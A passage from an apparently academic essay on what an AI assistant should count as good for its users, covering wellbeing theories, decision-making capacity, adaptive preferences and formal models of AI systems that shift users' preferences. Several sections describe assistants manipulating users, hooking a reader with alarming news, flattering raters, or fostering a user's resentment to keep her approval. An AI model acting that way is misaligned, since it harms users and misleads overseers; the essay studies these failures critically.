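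*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also does not commit to one philosophical doctrine. It calls for companies to offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks things through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The coach would briefly justify its challenges by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

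One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth. Approval ratings for single replies would not show this. Developers could follow up with users later, with their consent, and train on conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. An easier method is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, but researchers would first have to check that these features predict how people fare.

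The mode would also watch for changes across a conversation, such as lost sleep, rising distress or growing certainty based on weak evidence. The manic user's messages fit this description. The assistant would slow down, point out the pattern and, if necessary, suggest outside help.

However, the people who most need a coach may never choose one, and the manic user can overrule his coach. Given the null result of the UK advice trial, developers should also expect to need a great many follow-ups to learn anything from the outcomes. Measuring regret will miss people who never see what went wrong. The outcomes are also not neutral between theories. Anderson and colleagues count both reduced regret and more accurate beliefs as outcomes, so a developer must still decide what to do when a comforting falsehood leaves someone with no regrets.

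### A standard for the assistant's conduct

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that informed preferences help when people are mistaken, but not when their values have really changed, as may have happened in the case of the family letter. They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, much as we judge accountants by the standards of accounting as well as by whether their clients are pleased.

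They suggest that a good assistant would be unsure what the user prefers, and wouldn't assume that preferences in one part of life carry over to another. When the user faces a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would put the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, for example by trying to talk an angry user out of hurting someone.

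Developers already do some of this. They often ask paid raters whether a response is truthful or follows the instructions, and those questions are about good assistance rather than what the raters would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should do this openly, by training on people's judgements of how an ideal assistant behaves.

Role norms are especially useful in the family letter case, because a designer can judge the assistant's conduct without knowing whether the woman is right about her family. An assistant that spent months encouraging her resentment to keep her approval behaved badly, even if breaking with them turns out to be good for her.

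But the norms don't entirely replace a theory of wellbeing. An assistant can't prioritise someone's values without some idea of which ones are really theirs, and designers can't rule out manipulation without saying which changes of value are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they have no definitive list of norms, and think society will have to decide on one. Medicine has professional norms of this kind, but doctors and patients have long argued about what is good for patients, and still do.

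### The accounts compared

None of these writers discusses the four users, so the entries below apply their views to new cases. Shogenji would not accept the results as a test of his theory. He gives intuitions about imagined cases no weight in choosing between theories, partly because ideas of a good life differ so much between cultures. A designer still has a practical reason to compare the results, since the assistant will have to respond to people like these.

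| Account | Medicine label | Manic user | Letter to family | Wingsuit flyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal advisor | Correct the dose | Protect the savings, if the advisor is free of the mania | No single answer: earlier and later advisors may disagree | Help |
| Objective list or flourishing | Correct the dose | Protect his security and health | Favour keeping the ties, unless the family harms her | Unclear: pleasure and achievement against safety |
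| Value fulfilment | Correct the dose | Protect what he values over his whole life | Ask whether the break fits her other values | Help, if the risk fits the rest of his life |
| Concurrent dual subjectivism | Correct the dose | Protect the savings he will value later | Depends on what she goes on to value | Help, if he values flying when he does it |
| User's own view of their good | Correct the dose | Serve his lasting view, not tonight's | Help, if the break is now part of her view | Help |
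| Optional wellbeing mode | Correct the dose | Slow down and suggest outside help, but let him overrule it | Challenge her if she chose a coach, and check later for regret | Help, perhaps with questions from a coach |
| Norms for a good assistant | Correct the dose | Put his lasting values before the request | Stop steering her and help her think it through | Inform him and leave the choice to him |

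All seven accounts support correcting the dose, so a designer can build an assistant that does this without choosing among them. They also mostly favour protecting the manic user's savings. In his case they differ mainly over how firmly the assistant should act, which depends on more than a theory of what is good for him.

The accounts also agree on the basic values that Tiberius recommends starting from. An objective list theorist thinks health and friendship are good for the user, a value theorist thinks the user almost certainly values them, and an ideal-advisor theorist thinks an informed user would almost certainly want them. An assistant can therefore assume that a new user is better off healthy and with friends.

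The theories lead to different responses when a user is unlike most people. Suppose a calm man with few friends, who has been content this way for years, asks for help arranging his work so that he sees even fewer people. An assistant built on an objective list would keep suggesting that he see more people, while one built on his values would help him, perhaps after checking that he wasn't depressed.

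Jane's case is less clear-cut. If she asks for help with her sixth novel, an assistant that served her own view of her good would help her finish it, while one built on value fulfilment might also look for something that would frustrate her less. Under any of the accounts, the assistant should normally start by telling her honestly what is wrong with the manuscript. The choice of account matters only if she still wants to carry on after hearing this.

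In both cases, the person's values are a better guide than the list, because neither person is confused about what they want and an assistant that followed the list would nag them. The woman writing to her family is different, since the assistant may have given her the values it would now be serving. In cases like hers, developers can use an objective list to spot possible problems. If a user sleeps less, sees fewer people and spends more evenings with an assistant she rates ever more highly, its developers have good reason to look into what it has been telling her.

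## Setting a reference standard for a healthy, informed user

The manic user will probably recover, and anyone can then ask him whether he wanted his savings moved. Nobody will ever get to ask the fully informed self that Railton imagined. A designer could therefore give up on perfect knowledge and go by what people want in an ordinary good condition, when they are healthy, sober, rested, adequately informed and not manipulated. This condition is a person's standard state, and it suggests one more version of the account:

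*Version 6: x is good for S if and only if S, in her standard state and considering her actual situation, would want x for herself.*

The phrase "considering her actual situation" reflects Railton's point that the standard is what the idealised person would want for her actual self. A rested woman doesn't want to go to bed, but she would want her exhausted self to go.

"Standard-state account" is a description of views like this one, not the name of an established school. Someone could accept version 6 as a definition of a person's good or only as a way of estimating it. An objective list theorist could also use it to make such estimates. Either way, a designer needs a reference standard, which is a rule for deciding which state of the user counts as standard and for recognising departures from it.

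### Calm observers and normal conditions

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and otherwise normal. Brandt's 1959 summary of such theories describes the observer as "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal". The observer has to be impartial because these are theories of what is morally right. An assistant's user needn't be impartial about her own life, but the normality condition matters for her too, because without it an observer could know everything and still not mind pain. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) includes a similar condition, that the observer be "unimpaired".

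Harsanyi's favourable state of mind is closer to the standard of a healthy, informed user, because he applies it to people's preferences about their own lives. He plausibly sets aside a compulsive hand-washer's wishes, but a designer could not apply that judgement as a rule to the next case.

Another related idea comes from the theory of colour. On one popular view, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. It looks black under blue light but is still red, because blue light isn't a normal condition for judging colours. At a 1989 symposium, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that work this way, and asked whether value is one of them. In *Dispositional theories of value*, from the same symposium, Lewis (2009) counts something as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Smith (1989),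 another contributor, lists Firth's theory among the related views.

Lewis's conditions are ideal, not normal, and he treats what they are as a separate question. A standard-state theorist replaces them with conditions closer to normal, as daylight is for seeing colour. On this analogy, mania is like blue light, and the man's savings look unimportant to him only because he is manic. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because preferences have no agreed equivalent of daylight. With colour, people broadly agree about what counts as good light, and they can test someone for colour blindness without first settling what colour the tomato is.

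Aiming for an ordinary state makes the account easier to apply, because a designer can compare a prediction about a rested user with what she says after a night's sleep. Critics complain that we can't know how an omniscient observer would react. Kawall fairly replies that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, but nobody can check a prediction about an omniscient observer.

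### Four ways to fix the standard

The condition most people are in isn't a reliable standard for a healthy, informed user. Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, explains that it doesn't work as a standard of health because nearly everyone has some disease, with tooth decay almost universal, while unusual strength is perfectly healthy but far from average. Similarly, if most users of an assistant were short of sleep, tiredness still wouldn't be a good condition for choosing a pension.

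Boorse himself proposes that organisms are healthy when they function according to the natural design of their species. The function of a part, such as the heart, is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) defends his later formula, in which a condition is pathological if some part's ability to perform its function is statistically below normal for the person's species, sex and age. Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth, measures how efficiently parts function in a benchmark environment, so someone gasping for breath on Everest needn't have anything wrong with their lungs.

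Applying this to the manic user would mean finding a psychological function that is working below its normal level. Sleep regulation and risk assessment are good candidates. But in 1975 Boorse thought it an open question whether the vocabulary of health applies to mental conditions at all. He also insists that a disease can be good for the person who has it, as when flat feet keep a man from being drafted. He reserves the word "illness" for diseases serious enough to be undesirable, which entitle people to special treatment and some relief from blame. A purely biological standard therefore gives no reason to trust healthy people's preferences more than anyone else's. For example, infertility counts as a disease on his theory, but an infertile woman can judge a mortgage as well as her neighbours can.

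The second way to set the standard is to compare people with their own past. If the manic user normally sleeps eight hours and takes weeks to choose a washing machine, then three hours' sleep and a four-day-old business plan are a marked change. Psychiatrists already make a similar comparison, since the American diagnostic manual requires the symptoms of a manic episode to be a noticeable change from the person's usual behaviour. A personal baseline also makes an assistant less likely to treat eccentric people as unwell. The wingsuit flyer may have liked heights since he was six, and an assistant that compared him with his past self would find nothing unusual in his plans.

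But healthy people change too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, and that people put more weight on meaningful relationships as they age. Someone who converts to a religion, falls in love or has a baby may depart from their baseline faster than someone becoming ill. A designer could let the baseline move with the user, but then it would absorb any change that happens slowly enough. After six months of evening conversations, for example, the baseline of the woman writing to her family would include her resentment.

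Doctors have a more direct test, because they often have to decide whether a patient can consent to an operation. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities that make up decision-making capacity:

- understanding the relevant information, such as what the operation involves
- appreciating that the information applies to one's own situation
- reasoning with it, for example by comparing the options and their consequences
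- expressing a choice.

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. A man may understand that gangrene kills people who refuse surgery and still deny that his own black foot has gangrene. The manic user may fail in the same way, by being certain that the failure rate for new businesses doesn't apply to his.

Capacity is specific to a decision, so someone may be able to choose lunch but not a mortgage. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether a person has capacity either. In a large American study that Appelbaum and Grisso published in 1995, about half of the hospital patients with schizophrenia, and about three-quarters of those with depression, did adequately on all the researchers' measures of decision-making abilities. A designer who ignored the wishes of everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would wrong many of them.

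However, the test is meant to settle who makes a decision. It sets a minimum, and people well above that minimum still make choices that are bad for them. What the law permits when someone falls below it is a separate matter.

European consumer law uses an imaginary person as its standard. In a 1998 case about egg labelling, the EU's Court of Justice judged whether a label was misleading by its effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses the same figure. According to its preamble, the test is not statistical, so judges have to work out for themselves how such a person would typically react. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the judge considers an average member of that group.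 In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered customers insurance along with their loans, the Court accepted that even the average consumer may have cognitive biases.

The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, brings a similar idea to AI systems. It forbids subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies when the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Applying it means comparing the person's decision with the one they would have made with that ability intact, which is close to version 6. But the ban covers only techniques that a system uses on people, so it would not apply to an assistant that made the manic user's transfer because he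 asked for it.

The average consumer's tastes are a very poor guide to what is good for a particular person. The average consumer would never jump off a cliff in a wingsuit, for example, but a particular user might want to. A designer can still use the average consumer's level of attention and knowledge to check a product before anyone has used it. If a reasonably observant person could mistake the maximum daily dose on a reminder screen for a single dose, the designer should change the screen. Even if the screen passes this test, an individual user may still misread it at two in the morning.

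### Healthy people as judges of illness

Suppose a woman who has been deaf since birth asks an assistant to plan a weekend away. Her hearing is below normal for the species, so a designer who took "healthy" literally would have the assistant consider what she would want if she could hear. Under an imitation version, she might get concert tickets. Version 6 avoids this, because her hearing self would consider her actual situation. But bigger decisions, such as whether to have surgery or move to a town with a large deaf community, would still depend on a hearing person's opinion of deaf life.

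There is good evidence against relying on healthy people's opinion of life with an illness. Health economists often measure how bad a condition is by asking how many years of life people would give up to be rid of it. Someone who thinks ten years with the condition are worth six in full health gives it a value of 0.6. In a well-known 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at about 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at about 0.56.

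Healthy people also seem to misjudge how patients feel from day to day. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers when prompted over a week. The two groups' moods were similar, although the healthy participants had expected the patients to be much less happy. In a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed and mostly communicate with their eyes, 47 of the 65 whose answers the researchers analysed said they were happy. That figure leaves out most of the people the researchers had contacted, who may well have been less happy.

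One explanation is that when healthy people imagine losing their health, they forget that patients get used to their condition, make other plans and spend most of the day thinking about other things. If so, "vividly imagining" a condition can make a healthy person's judgement worse by focusing their attention on what they would lose.

Patients can be wrong too. They may use the scale differently, counting an average day as a good one because they compare it with last month. The patients in the mood study also mistakenly thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who used to have a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, rated life with one about as low as people who had never had one, and well below those who still did. The former patients had experienced both states, so experience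 alone doesn't make people agree. The gap also doesn't appear everywhere, since a 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference overall between patients' ratings and the public's.

These qualifications weaken the case for preferring patients' ratings, but they don't support the claim that healthy people are better judges. On the usual standard-state account, the healthy self's preferences take priority because that self is healthy. In the dialysis studies, though, being healthy seemed to mean knowing less about life on dialysis.

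Some philosophers would go further and deny that the deaf woman is badly off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Elizabeth Barnes regards disability as a "mere difference" from the norm, like race or sexuality, and thinks it makes people worse off mainly because of how society treats them. A designer who doesn't accept this about every disability can still recognise that deafness is no reason to doubt someone's weekend plans.

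The other standards do much better than the biological one here. The woman's baseline has always been a deaf life, and she has all four abilities. EU law might place her in a vulnerable group if a trader exploited her disability, but that would be no reason to doubt her tastes. The success of these standards suggests a narrower meaning for "healthy" in version 6. A healthy user should be one with no condition that disturbs how they form or weigh the preference at issue. A patient with kidney failure would normally count as healthy in this sense, unless the illness has made them confused. Someone with a high fever may not, even though the fever will soon pass.

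### Values that come with a disorder

Anorexia is a much harder case, because the disorder can change what a person cares about while leaving her able to reason. Jacinta Tan, a psychiatrist, and her colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, for a study reported in several papers from 2003. Most did well on a standard test of the four abilities. They understood that starvation could kill them, and they could discuss treatment sensibly. But being thin mattered enormously to them, and to some it mattered more than staying alive. Some also described the illness as part of who they were and found it hard to imagine themselves without it.

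The capacity test is meant to detect impairment, but here the results are mostly normal. We could add a fifth ability, such as having values that don't come from a disorder. Tan and her colleagues called values that do come from one "pathological values", and suggested that they may affect a person's competence. But it is hard to say what makes a value pathological. If it is pathological because it came from an illness, the rule covers too much. A man may become kinder after a severe depression, or take up painting during one, without either being a symptom. If it is pathological because it is bad for the person, the designer has assumed what the account was supposed to explain.

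A biological standard works slightly better, because starvation affects the mind. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War, 36 healthy men lived on about half their normal food for six months, and many became depressed, withdrawn and obsessed with food. So researchers can identify one disturbance in anorexia without taking a view on thinness. The assistant could give more weight to what a woman with anorexia says after she has eaten properly for a while. This is harder if she has been ill for ten years and her values don't change as she regains weight.

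Her wishes before she became ill are a less useful guide than they might seem. If she became ill at 13, they are a child's wishes, and few people of 21 would want an assistant to consult what they wanted at 12. Comparing her with the average consumer, who has no particular attachment to being thin, shows only that she is not average.

What people with anorexia say about their own treatment is more useful. In a 2010 study, Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently recovered from it. They generally thought compulsory treatment was right when someone's life was in danger, although they cared a great deal about how parents and staff treated them. So a patient may resist treatment today while accepting that people in her condition sometimes need it. If she has said so herself, she has given an assistant a reason, independent of its designer's views, to treat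 her wish to be thin as the illness's influence. This argument doesn't work for a patient who calmly denies that people in her condition ever need compulsory treatment, both now and whenever she is better nourished. For her, a designer's best option is probably Tiberius's argument that starving defeats her other values, such as the friendships she is losing or the degree she can't finish, which goes beyond asking whether she is in her standard state.

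### Wanting what you can get

Sen's point about people who learn to want less raises a different problem. For example, a woman of 30 asks an assistant for help finding cleaning work close to home. Her family took her out of school at 11 and always told her that study was not for people like her. When the assistant mentions a free evening course, she says she isn't interested.

None of the four standards gives a reason to question her decision, because a standard state is a condition of the person and what went wrong for her was in her circumstances. She is healthy, and she wants what she has wanted for years. She understands the course, knows that she could attend it, compares it with her other options and says no. An average consumer would see nothing unusual in her choice either, especially if most women in her neighbourhood left school when she did.

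The requirement that she be adequately informed is more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He may stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. He might be better off outside, though nothing is wrong with his mind. A leaflet about gardening would not adequately inform someone like him, but a week of doing the work might. Similarly, the woman who left school might need to sit in on a lesson or two before we can learn much from her "no".

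Poverty can also affect decisions more directly. Some studies that Kanwal and Tran review suggest that scarcity makes people give more weight to immediate relief and less to the long term. If she needs money for rent by Friday, her refusal of a two-year course may come from the same pressure. She isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the rent is due. An assistant could find her an emergency grant and ask about the course again once she has paid the rent.

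Anyone who trusts the dialysis patients but doubts this woman needs to explain why. They have all adjusted to a situation they didn't choose, and have come to value the life they can have. A theory of what is good for people can't start by assuming that her adjustment is bad for her and theirs is good for them.

A better explanation is that the patients usually know what the alternative is like, and most still want it. Many patients who rate life on dialysis fairly highly would still accept a transplant. Their rating shows that they live well with the disease, not that they would choose to keep it. The woman who left school, by contrast, has turned down the alternative without a fair chance to learn what it is like. This is also why Sidgwick asked what people would desire if they assumed they could attain it.

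That explanation doesn't cover the deaf woman, who has never heard anything and so knows as little about hearing as the monk knows about gardening. But hearing people know just as little about growing up deaf, and the ratings studies give us little confidence in their guesses. When neither side knows the other's life, a designer has no good reason to let the majority's view prevail. The assistant can tell her about an implant if she seems not to know about it, and otherwise go by what she wants.

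### People with no healthy baseline

Some people have never been in anything like a standard state as adults. If a man has been depressed since he was 12, comparing him with his past self would make depression the standard. He might say that he has never enjoyed company and doesn't expect to. Without a healthy baseline, an assistant can't tell whether this comes from his temperament or his illness.

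Most people who recover from depression see more of their friends, but some were solitary before they became depressed and are solitary afterwards. If an assistant couldn't tell what a depressed user would want when healthy and relied on statistics instead, it would be substituting other people's preferences for the user's own, as it would if it used the average consumer as its standard.

The four abilities are more useful here because an assistant can assess them without knowing the man's history. He may well be able to understand, weigh and express a choice between two jobs but be unable to believe that either could make him happier. The assistant could then rely on his judgement about pay and travelling time and be more careful about his prediction that nothing will help. It could also compare his better days with his worse ones. If he is keener to see his sister whenever he has slept,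 that is some evidence of what he would want if he slept more often, even though he isn't healthy on either kind of day.

Other people may notice things about him that he can't. Kawall quotes Marilyn Friedman's view that talking with others is the best way to correct our biases, because we often can't see them ourselves. The sister may remember that he used to love fishing, or point out that he says he hates parties and then stays until midnight. She may also be wrong about him, for the reasons Tiberius gave when discussing parents and former partners.

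For people with lifelong intellectual disabilities, even a better day may be the wrong standard. A designer who imagined one of them with average intelligence would be imagining a different person. It makes more sense to improve the conditions than the person, by using plain words and pictures, allowing more time, and having someone they trust in the room. The standard is then the state in which they decide as well as they can.

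### Can "healthy" be defined without assuming what is good?

All of this depends on how health is defined, and some definitions make version 6 circular. The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". If a person's good is what they would want when healthy, and being healthy means having complete wellbeing, then a designer has to know what is good for people before working out what a healthy person would want.

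The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass, and reports that some people will accept this as the best life for her if she is informed and "not suffering from some neurosis". That condition seems reasonable as long as there is evidence of neurosis besides the counting. If the counting is the only symptom, the diagnosis is just a way of rejecting what she wants. The philosopher Crispin Wright makes the general point that if a theorist defines suitable conditions as whatever it takes to get the right answer, the theory will always be true but nobody will learn anything from it.

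Until the 1970s, the dominant view in psychiatry was that homosexuality is a mental illness. An assistant built then to serve its users' healthy preferences would have treated a gay man's wish to live with his partner as a symptom. Philosophers of medicine disagree about what this history shows. Constructivists, who think that judgements of disease rest entirely on human values, point out that the classification changed because of moral lobbying and not a new discovery. Naturalists, who think that facts about biological function determine whether a body or mind is malfunctioning, reply that the psychiatrists had failed to follow their own principles and that activists made them notice.

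A designer can't use natural function to decide whose wishes to trust. Boorse tries to define health without values, but the functions in his naturalist account serve survival and reproduction, and few people want an assistant to improve their preferences according to how many children they will have. A biologist could argue that same-sex desire departs from natural function, and Boorse would rightly say that this is no evidence about whether it is undesirable.

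The best reply is to set a standard that requires less than health. The designer needs to recognise only the conditions that disturb how someone forms and weighs preferences. The designer can describe these by what the person is able to do, such as remember what they read ten minutes ago, accept that a risk they assign to everyone else also applies to them, and give the same reasons tomorrow. Boorse compares health with intelligence, which most people value but which researchers can define as the ability to perform certain tasks. The ability to make a decision can be defined descriptively in the same way. Whether to care about it is a value judgement, but a modest one that most users would make for themselves, since very few people would rather be confused when choosing a pension.

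For this reply to work, the designer has to decide what counts as a sign of impairment before looking at what the user wants. One check is to keep the signs the same and change the request. Suppose the manic user, with the same three hours' sleep and the same racing messages, asked to put all his savings into paying off his mortgage. If the assistant would question his state of mind only when he mentions the business, it is reacting to the plan. The stakes may justify more care over one request than the other, but they are not evidence about his condition. The same check would have protected the gay man. His memory, grasp of the facts and reasoning were unimpaired, so a psychiatrist who ignored what he wanted would have found nothing to treat.

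A standard that ignores what people want will also pass the calm, well-nourished woman who still puts being thin above everything else, and the woman who has never considered going back to school. Most of us think both women would be better off wanting something else, but psychiatrists once thought the same about gay men. It is therefore safer for a designer not to count these wishes as impairments, and to say openly that any remaining concern rests on something other than the women's state of mind. The concern might be that the first woman would lose her friendships and her degree by starving herself, and that the second has never had a fair look at the course.

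## Which preferences count when the system changes them

The woman writing to her family may be healthy, rested and well informed today, and may have been so before her evening conversations began. A standard based only on her condition would then accept both her earlier preferences and her current ones, which the assistant helped to produce. Training can make this worse if developers reward an assistant for satisfying whatever users come to want, because they then also reward it for giving users wants that are easy to satisfy.

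### Preferences inside the model

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

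*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a person's reward function can change. The model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule gives the probability that an action takes the person from one combination of situation and cognitive state to another. A single action can therefore change both the world and how the person will judge the next action.

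Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want to see them all the time, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so someone has to decide which one counts. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. They assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action affects it. No real designer knows this, but the assumption is useful because any difficulty that remains can't be due to missing data.

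### Two months of news

Suppose a man gets his news from an assistant. Each month, the assistant either informs him with short, accurate summaries or hooks him with alarming stories picked to keep him reading. With his ordinary, informed preferences, he rates a month of informing at 6 and a month of hooking at 2. A month of hooking gives him captured preferences, so that he craves the alarming stories and rates hooking at 12 and informing at 1. He starts with informed preferences, and the assistant chooses how to provide his news for two months.

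The first method scores each month by the preferences he holds at the time. Informing him twice scores 6 + 6 = 12. Hooking him twice scores 2 in the first month, when he would rather have had the summaries, and 12 in the second, for a higher total of 14. The gap grows with time, since over n months hooking scores 12n − 10 and informing scores 6n. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the system could get without changing them, this method favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

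The result is more lopsided if we score both months by the preferences he ends up with. The captured man also rates the first month at 12 in retrospect, so hooking him scores 24 and informing him still scores 12.

Scoring by the preferences he started with reverses the result, and informing wins by 12 to 4. But this rule fails when another app has already hooked the man before the assistant meets him. Suppose a month of informing would restore his informed preferences. By his starting preferences, hooking him twice scores 24 and informing him twice scores 2, so the assistant should keep him hooked. A standard fixed at his informed preferences still favours informing, by 12 to 4.

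### Eight ways of scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system, four of which appeared earlier in the news example. The table applies all eight to that example. Some need an option of doing nothing, so suppose the assistant can also stay silent for a month. Silence leaves the man's preferences unchanged, and he rates it 5 whether or not he is captured.

| Scoring rule | Ratings that count | He starts informed | He starts captured |
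|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at the time of each action | Hook | Hook |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Hook | Hook |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Inform | Hook |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had each month without the assistant | Inform | Hook |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at the time, but only for policies that leave his preferences as they would have been anyway | Inform | Hook |
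| Myopic | Those he has at the time, planning only one month ahead | Inform | Hook |
| Privileged | One fixed set, here his informed preferences | Inform | Inform |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each compared with doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Developers already use something like the first two rules. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to real-time scoring, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training on human approval is closer to final scoring, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Flattery or a confident tone can win their approval even if they would have objected to being influenced that way beforehand. Both comparisons are rough and depend on simplifying assumptions about the training.

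Initial scoring uses the user's starting preferences, which the assistant cannot alter, but it discourages good changes in preferences as well as bad ones. In another of the paper's examples, developers fit a therapy chatbot to what a user called Charlie approves of at the start, and it encourages unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. If Bob initially believes conspiracy theories but begins to doubt them, initial scoring favours showing him more of them to win him back.

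People change anyway, so natural-shifts scoring rates each action by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the AI. The captured man would have stayed captured, so hooking him scores higher. If he would have recovered by the second month without help, the best-scoring plan is to hook him in the first month and inform him in the second, for 12 + 6 = 18. Hooking him would have prevented the recovery, but that doesn't affect the score.

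The constrained version also forbids any policy that changes how his preferences develop. This protects the informed man but rules out helping the captured one recover. A designer who followed this rule couldn't offer teaching, therapy or many other useful services that exist to change what people think and want.

Myopic scoring removes the reward for influencing users over a long period, but it can still reward influence that works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less later, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe a video site that always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session, then retrains on the results. Under simplified conditions, repeating this leads to the same behaviour as planning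 for the whole session.

### Why unanimity leads to inaction

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

This works well if all the person's possible future selves want some help. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both would think either career is better than staying stuck. An assistant may therefore encourage either one.

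For the man who wants news, only doing nothing passes the rule. Over two months, doing nothing scores 10 by both his informed and his captured preferences. Informing him scores 12 by his informed preferences but only 2 by his captured ones, and hooking him scores 4 by his informed preferences and 24 by his captured ones, so both fail. A month of each scores 13 by his captured preferences, which is better than doing nothing, but 8 by his informed ones, which is worse. Combining either with a month of doing nothing also fails. Doing nothing will always pass because it is the baseline the rule uses for comparison.

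Each state the person could reach adds another possible veto. Even a man who has never been captured can't get accurate news, because the captured man he might become would object. Because the rule is meant to avoid deciding which preferences are legitimate, it gives preferences produced by manipulation the same veto as any others. Kanwal and Tran also object that, in practice, the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

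An assistant that never acts helps no one, including the wingsuit flyer. Designers could still use the rule to flag actions that some possible version of the user would object to, and then consider whether that version's preferences should count.

### What a fixed standard assumes

Of the standards in the table, only the privileged one gets the captured man his summaries. This seems to support fixing a standard and holding the assistant to it, but the result depends on the example's assumption that his informed preferences were the right ones. If a designer had fixed the standard at his captured preferences, hooking would have won by 24 to 2, even for a man who started out informed. The calculation doesn't determine which set of preferences the designer should choose.

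Carroll and colleagues make this point with two cases. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her, she has more energy and is glad to be nudged, even on days when she is tired. Her case has the same ratings as Bob's: the original self rates inaction at 10 and influence at −100, while the changed self rates inaction at −100 and influence at 100. Many people would side with the original Bob and at least hesitate over Diana. If they are right to treat the cases differently, no formula based only on these ratings can give the right answer in both. A designer also has to know things the ratings don't capture, such as whether the influence works through false beliefs, so the reference standard has to come from evidence about the user's condition and history.

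The standard also has to be one that the system can't control. Suppose a developer asks users every year what they want from the assistant when they are at their best, and updates the standard from their answers. If the assistant has already changed what users want, their answers will reflect that change, so regular updates don't prevent it from locking in those preferences. A record from before the influence began is safer, but it won't reflect any good reasons users have since found for changing their minds. Updates should therefore draw at least partly on evidence that the assistant did not produce.

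Even a correct standard can be dangerous if it leaves out how the person's life will feel. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life. An assistant that judged everything by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. An ideal advisor would at least consider what being a poet would be like for him, though it might still share the ambition.

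The real-time and final results also depend on the assumption that a 12 from the captured man means twice as much as a 6 from the informed one. He might just be more excitable when captured. If his captured ratings counted half as much, hooking him twice would score 2 + 6 = 8 in real time, less than informing him. The initial and privileged rules avoid this problem because they use one set of ratings throughout.

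### What users would have wanted anyway

An earlier proposal estimates what people would have come to want without the system, and uses this as a standard the system cannot change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. They train a model to infer people's preferences from these records and to predict, before anyone deploys a new recommender, how it would change those preferences.

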